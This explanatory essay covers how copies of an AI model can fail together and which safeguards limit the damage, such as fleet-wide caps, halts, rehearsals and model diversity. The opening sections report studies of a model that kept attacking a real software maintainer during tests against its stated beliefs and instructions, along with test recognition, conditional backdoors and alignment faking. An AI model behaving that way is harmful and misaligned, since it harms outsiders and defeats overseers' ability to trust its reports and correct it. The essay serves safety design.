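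During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this belief explained its conduct. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

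After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Its conduct evidently did not depend on its professed belief that the target was simulated. A developer who had only interviewed the model would have gotten a reassuring but wrong answer, which is a reason to distrust what a model says it would do in an emergency.

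Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking tasks and tested eight models on them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
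| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it identified practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. This is the study's closest result to the first premise of the treacherous turn, that a model's conduct depends on its chance of success. But the models seem to have been working to finish their task and had no evident plan to wait for a better moment, so the result is not evidence of treachery.

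Another reason Opus 5.5's score is hard to interpret is that the newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better dispositions and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because the model described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs.

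### From conditional conduct to a common start

Researchers have trained models to behave normally until their input indicates a certain date or event, and then to behave differently. A model's weights can therefore encode such a condition, and every copy of the model would have it. Because the researchers put the condition there on purpose, their results are weak evidence about how often ordinary training would produce one.

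The July incident offers some evidence on how alike the copies would be. Nine of 43 runs of the same model on the same challenge, about 21 percent, went wrong in this way, which supports the view that copies would not all fail together. But *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the worst run, it began the attack on the software project in 83 percent of replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. The comparison is rough, because the replays started from a run that was known to end in an attack. Still, it suggests that much of the variation between copies came from what had happened earlier in each run, and that copies in the same situation will mostly make the same choice.

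Copies of a model can make the same choice even when they receive different information. AISI varied which facts about the maintainer each copy of Mythos 5 received, and every copy attacked until they were explicitly told not to.

These runs took place separately, with no shared trigger, so they provide no estimate of the spread of onset times in a working fleet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did act together, but they exchanged messages, and participation grew over days. A more direct test would show the same forged report to several thousand simulated instances, with tasks as varied as a real fleet's, and record when each one changed its behaviour. Models that recognised the simulation could still distort the measurement, and they might all recognise it at once.

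## Safeguards that do not wait for an alarm

When thousands of copies of a model can make the same bad choice within an hour, a developer needs safeguards in place beforehand. It can limit what the copies can do, install automatic halts, test likely triggers on a few instances in advance, and divide the work among different models. Each of these has drawbacks every day, though the developer may seldom need the protection. Once a fault has appeared, the developer still has to decide how fast to send out a correction that may itself be faulty.

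### Caps on a fleet's actions

A program outside the model can limit how often each instance does something risky, such as making a payment. Let a be the largest number of harmful actions that an instance can take in an hour, N the number of instances and D the delay in hours, from the onset of the fault until the whole fleet has stopped. The number of harmful actions is then at most

a × N × D

The program cannot tell a wrong payment from a right one, so the cap has to apply to all payments, and in the worst case they are all wrong. To keep harmful actions within a chosen limit L, the developer needs

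a ≤ L ÷ (N × D)

Suppose 10,000 instances pay companies' bills, and the developer can tolerate 5,000 wrong payments.

| Delay until the fleet stops | Highest safe cap for each instance |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 payments an hour |
| 1 hour | 1 payment every 2 hours |
| 10 hours | 1 payment every 20 hours |
| 5 days | 1 payment every 10 days |

An instance that normally makes two payments an hour could work under the cap for a ten-minute delay, but not under the stricter caps. Most faults that AI companies have disclosed lasted for days. With delays that long, a cap strict enough to be safe would leave the agents almost useless. Limiting the size of each payment would allow more payments for the same total loss, but people would then have to pay the large bills themselves.

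A cap on each instance also has to tighten as the fleet grows, which is easy to overlook because the cap looks as strict as before. A limit on the whole fleet avoids this problem. Suppose the fleet normally makes 20,000 payments an hour, and a program stops it once it makes 30,000 within an hour. A fault that made the agents attempt a million payments an hour would reach the limit in under two minutes. The loss would be limited to 30,000 payments, however large the fleet was and however long people took to notice.

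Such limits work best against sudden bursts. If a fault doubled the number of payments, as the year-end fault in the bill-paying fleet did, the fleet would make about 15,000 duplicate payments over 45 minutes before it reached the limit. If a fault sent the usual number of payments to the wrong accounts, the fleet would never reach the limit. A more specific check, such as refusing to pay the same bill twice, would stop every duplicate, but only a developer who had thought of duplicates would install it. A genuine rush of bills can also trigger the fleet-wide limit when nothing is wrong.

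### Review before irreversible actions

A developer cannot afford to check every action in advance, so it has to choose. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, proposes three criteria:

- **Stakes.** An agent that handles financial data, affects people's health or alters critical code needs more checking than one that schedules meetings or summarises documents.
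- **Reversibility.** The report classes financial transfers, deleted records and sent messages as irreversible. Work in a sandbox is reversible.
- **Affordances, or what the agent's design enables it to do.** An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one with a fixed routine.

Review before an action is most justified when the action is both high-stakes and irreversible. If an action is serious but reversible, a check afterwards may be enough, provided it happens before other work depends on the result. As with the bank withdrawals, the developer has to judge the stakes as if every instance took the action at once.

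Human review is expensive. If a fleet takes 1 million actions an hour, one in 1,000 needs a person's approval, and each approval takes three minutes, the developer needs 50 reviewers on duty day and night. An event that multiplied the requests by five would leave most of them waiting, as the robotaxis' requests were in San Francisco. Automated review is cheaper, but Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with warnings or miss critical failures.

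Sometimes a developer can make an irreversible action reversible for a while. Software can keep deleted files for 30 days, and a bank can hold a payment overnight before sending it. If the hold is longer than the total delay, the developer can cancel all the bad payments before any money moves. This works only if something reveals the fault during the hold. If the first sign would be a complaint from a customer who has lost money, holding the payments only delays the loss and the complaint.

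### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a fault at Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, cost the firm over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in a settled order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight had installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter this old code used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the code. The new release reused a setting that had once switched the old code on, so when trading opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212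 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

Knight's lack of a procedure for disconnecting a faulty system was a bigger problem than detection. Its computers had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error before the market opened, though nobody acted on them, and senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as trading began. Technicians then searched for the cause while the system kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run the old code as well.

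The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could stop the orders. The positions reached about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold. At the average pace, they would have passed $2 million within a second. An automatic stop at that limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss, even if no one knew what was wrong.

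The SEC also points to the lack of a control comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Such a comparison would have worked however busy the market was, unlike a limit on the rate of trading. A US rule already required brokers to have automatic controls against duplicate orders and orders beyond a preset limit.

### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

An automatic halt worked during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. US share indices, already down more than 4 percent that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the futures and stock market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

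At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to match 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The traders who usually buy from hurried sellers could not absorb so much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning.

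At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. One case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but no human supervisor could have stepped in so quickly.

The pause covered only the futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. The circuit breaker for the whole stock market required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 percent. Under the rules of the time, even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m. A halt can fail because it covers only one part of a connected system, or because its designers assumed that trouble would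 come earlier in the day.

### Whether halts calm a market

The current US circuit breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, concludes that the halts seem to have calmed the market without doing harm. Price swings subsided soon after each halt, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes. But the group was partly judging its own system, and it could not observe what would have happened without the halts.

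*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after each reopening, but trading volume also increased and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Investment Executive reports similar research by the World Federation of Exchanges, which found that selling pressure eased after the halts but the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

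A halt may also speed up the fall it is supposed to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of investors who fear that a halt will trap them in falling shares. They sell before it comes, so prices swing more violently as they near the threshold, a pattern known as the "magnet effect". Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that the researchers found the pattern their model predicted in trading data from 2013 to 2020.

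The MWCB Working Group saw no such effect at the 7 percent threshold. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07 percent and then reversed direction. On the four days with halts, it kept falling after trading resumed, to levels with no obvious connection to the 13 percent threshold. Both findings may be right, since prices can become more volatile near a threshold without always reaching it.

The evidence is clearer that a threshold should not be too low. When the US breaker first tripped, in 1997, the Dow had fallen only 4.54 percent, and the regulator's staff later judged that the thresholds had been much too low. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker with a 5 percent threshold, which tripped on two of its first four days and was soon abolished.

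Halts can also set off more halts. On 24 August 2015, safeguards delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that funds holding these shares then fell steeply because traders could not see what the shares were worth. The falls set off 1,278 automatic halts in 327 funds and similar products, a count that The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* also gives.

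US exchanges now use a milder measure for single shares. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. Exchanges refuse trades outside the band, and if the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, they pause trading in that share for five minutes. The older circuit breakers for single shares acted only after an extreme trade, so one mistaken trade could trigger them.

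An AI developer could copy this sequence. A program could refuse single actions outside a normal range, then pause the affected task if the attempts continued, and stop the whole fleet only if many instances kept making such attempts. Finding something to measure is harder for a developer than for a stock exchange, which has prices. A developer can count payments, deletions or messages between agents, but a fault like GPT-4o's flattery would not have changed any of these counts.

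### Rehearsing the trigger

In a rehearsal, the developer exposes a test group to a feared condition before it would normally occur, when it can affect only a few instances, and compares the group with unexposed instances. To create the condition, the developer can set the group's clocks to 31 December, make a data service return errors, or simulate an earthquake that sends hundreds of requests to the help desk at once.

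A small test group can reveal a lot, because a trigger that affects every instance will affect the group too. If a trigger makes 2 percent of instances fail, a group of 300 has a 99.8 percent chance of including at least one that fails. If none of the 300 fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the share of instances that would fail. In a fleet of 100,000, that could still mean 1,000 failures in the same hour, so the developer may need a larger group if that is too many.

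Rehearsals can test the response as well as the trigger. The systems that distribute US share prices test the circuit breaker four times a year. In 2019 the exchanges prepared to rehearse the morning after a 20 percent fall, a level at which the breaker has never tripped. According to the MWCB Working Group, they found that their plans for reopening differed and that one system would have rejected the main exchanges' closing prices after such a halt. They corrected both problems in March 2020, the same month that the breaker tripped four times at a lower threshold.

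A rehearsal can do harm if it is not separate enough from real work. In October 2011, Knight Capital tested its disaster recovery over a weekend with invented market data. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data and some restrictions to that system, but did not examine whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it left its simulated hacking tests connected to the internet.

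Rehearsals cover only the triggers that people imagine, and even those soon form too many combinations to test. Fifty conditions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a fault may appear only when three particular conditions coincide, such as a public holiday, a failed data service and a request in Hindi. Practising the response also prepares staff for triggers that nobody imagined, because staff who can stop the fleet in five minutes can do so whatever the cause.

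### The beta factor

If copies fail together because they are alike, a developer can try to make them less alike. The more causes of failure the versions still share, the less this helps.

Engineers have long faced the same problem with backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling common cause failures to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. A simple measure is the beta factor, β, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes as the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause rather than occurring independently.

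Suppose a reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool it, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail once in a million attempts. If a tenth of them have a common cause, such as faulty maintenance, both pumps fail about once in 10,000 attempts. For a failure probability of p, the chance that both fail is approximately

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

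The first term is much larger here. A third pump with the same β would hardly help, because the common cause disables all three.

Splitting a fleet's work evenly between two AI models works differently, because part of the fleet fails when either model fails. Suppose a public event has a 1 percent chance of making any given model fail, and β is again 0.1.

| | One model | Two models, half the work each |
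|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet fails | 1% | 0.11% |
| Half of the fleet fails | 0% | 1.8% |
| Average share of the fleet that fails | 1% | 1% |

The mixture leaves the average loss unchanged but replaces a rare total failure with a partial failure that is nearly twice as common. This is better if losing the whole fleet is much more than twice as bad as losing half, for instance because the surviving half could take over the urgent work.

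### How differently separate programs fail

In the classic 1986 test of software diversity, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write programs from the same specification without discussing the work. (John Knight had no connection with Knight Capital.) The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Engineers hoped that running several programs side by side and taking the majority answer would override any single program's mistake.

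Knight and Leveson ran 27 finished programs on a million test cases. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9 percent of cases, yet as many as eight failed on the same case. Two or more programs failed together 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone would still make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and the students who wrote the programs gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hard.

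In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Agents from five companies wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages. The programs that passed an initial test seem to have been more reliable than the students' programs, but Shape of Code shows that their failures were also far from independent.

| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
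|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' observed numbers are almost the same in all three languages. This suggests that their mistakes came mostly from how they understood the task, so changing the language added little diversity. However, this evidence comes from only one task, which was hard to specify.

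Different programs are still useful if the system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed. A developer could similarly block a payment when two models disagree about it. This catches every mistake that only one model makes, but it fails when both make the same mistake.

### Shared errors among models and safety methods

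Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. In the second, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 percent.

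Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong at the same time, so they are not beta factors. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

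Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of them were probably poor candidates whom any good system would reject, but the result shows that using a variety of models may do little to protect a person whom one of them misjudges.

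A developer can also vary its safety methods, but methods that share a weakness can all fail together, just as audits can. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods for aligning AI with seven conditions that could defeat them. Three methods that are easy to add to present-day training had almost all of their weaknesses in common:

- training on people's ratings of a model's answers;
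- training on another AI's ratings;
- training a stronger model on a weaker one's judgments.

All three could fail, for example, if a model began early in training to pretend that it had the intended aims, or if judging an answer was about as hard as producing it. Two other methods complemented each other better in theory. One has AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and the other alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument rather than measured failures, so it is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating risk.

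Diversity also has ongoing drawbacks. A developer that splits its customers evenly between two models must test and monitor both, and each model produces only half as much evidence about its own faults. If both have the same flaw, the developer may have to correct it separately in each. One model may also be worse at the job, and then half of the customers receive poorer service every day.

### Fast corrections and slow ones

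A correction sent to every instance at once can spread a new fault as widely as CrowdStrike's file did. Sending it in stages limits that damage, but if the correction works, most instances go on doing harm until it reaches them.

The choice depends on four quantities. Let h be the harm that the existing fault does per hour, S the hours that a staged release takes, q the chance that the correction is itself faulty, and G the harm that a faulty correction would do if everyone received it at once. If staging would catch a faulty correction almost without harm, and most of the fleet has to wait until the end, sending it at once is better when

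h × S > q × G

Suppose a fault costs $10,000 an hour, staging a correction takes 24 hours, and a bad correction would cost $10 million. Sending the correction at once is better if the chance that it is faulty is below 2.4 percent. A new correction written in a hurry might have a 5 percent chance of being faulty, while going back to an older version that engineers have recently tested might have a 0.1 percent chance. The developer could also stop the fleet during staging, at a cost of $4,000 an hour in lost work.

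| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Tested rollback, sent at once | $10,000 |
| New fix in stages, with the fleet stopped | $96,000 |
| New fix in stages, with the fleet running | $240,000 |
| New fix, sent at once | $500,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the ranking is plausible for many services. If the fault cost $50,000 an hour, staging the fix with the fleet running would cost $1.2 million, which is more than sending the new fix at once would cost. Stopping the fleet would still be much cheaper than either.

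The best policy in the table assumes that the rollback has been tested. Knight Capital's technicians thought they were undoing a bad change when they removed the new code, but they spread the fault to seven more servers. A rollback can fail because data, tools or other software have changed since the old version last ran. The developer therefore has to keep that version ready and try it regularly on a small group under current conditions. Even then, the developer can first send the rollback to 1 percent of the fleet for five minutes, a delay that costs about $830 at $10,000 an hour.

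If the old version has the same fault, the developer can instead withdraw a permission across the whole fleet, for example by blocking all payments, and then roll out the proper fix in stages. Removing an ability is usually safer than adding new behaviour, but one of Cloudflare's outages began when engineers switched off an internal testing tool. Withdrawing a permission needs rehearsal for the same reason that a rollback does.

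A complete stop is the most reliable way to prevent further bad actions, but it can do great damage where people depend on the service, as the stalled robotaxis showed. Restarting also carries a risk, because all the waiting work arrives at once. US exchanges now let stock index futures resume trading five minutes before shares do, so traders have some idea of prices when the main market opens. An AI developer could likewise restart a small part of the fleet and watch it before restarting the rest.

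For essential services, the developer needs a backup that can take over while the fleet is stopped. A second model that already does half of the work costs less than keeping human staff on call. If 30 percent of the work is urgent, the second model can do all of it by setting aside its routine tasks, so no spare capacity is needed. This works only if the second model can do every urgent task and does not have the same fault.
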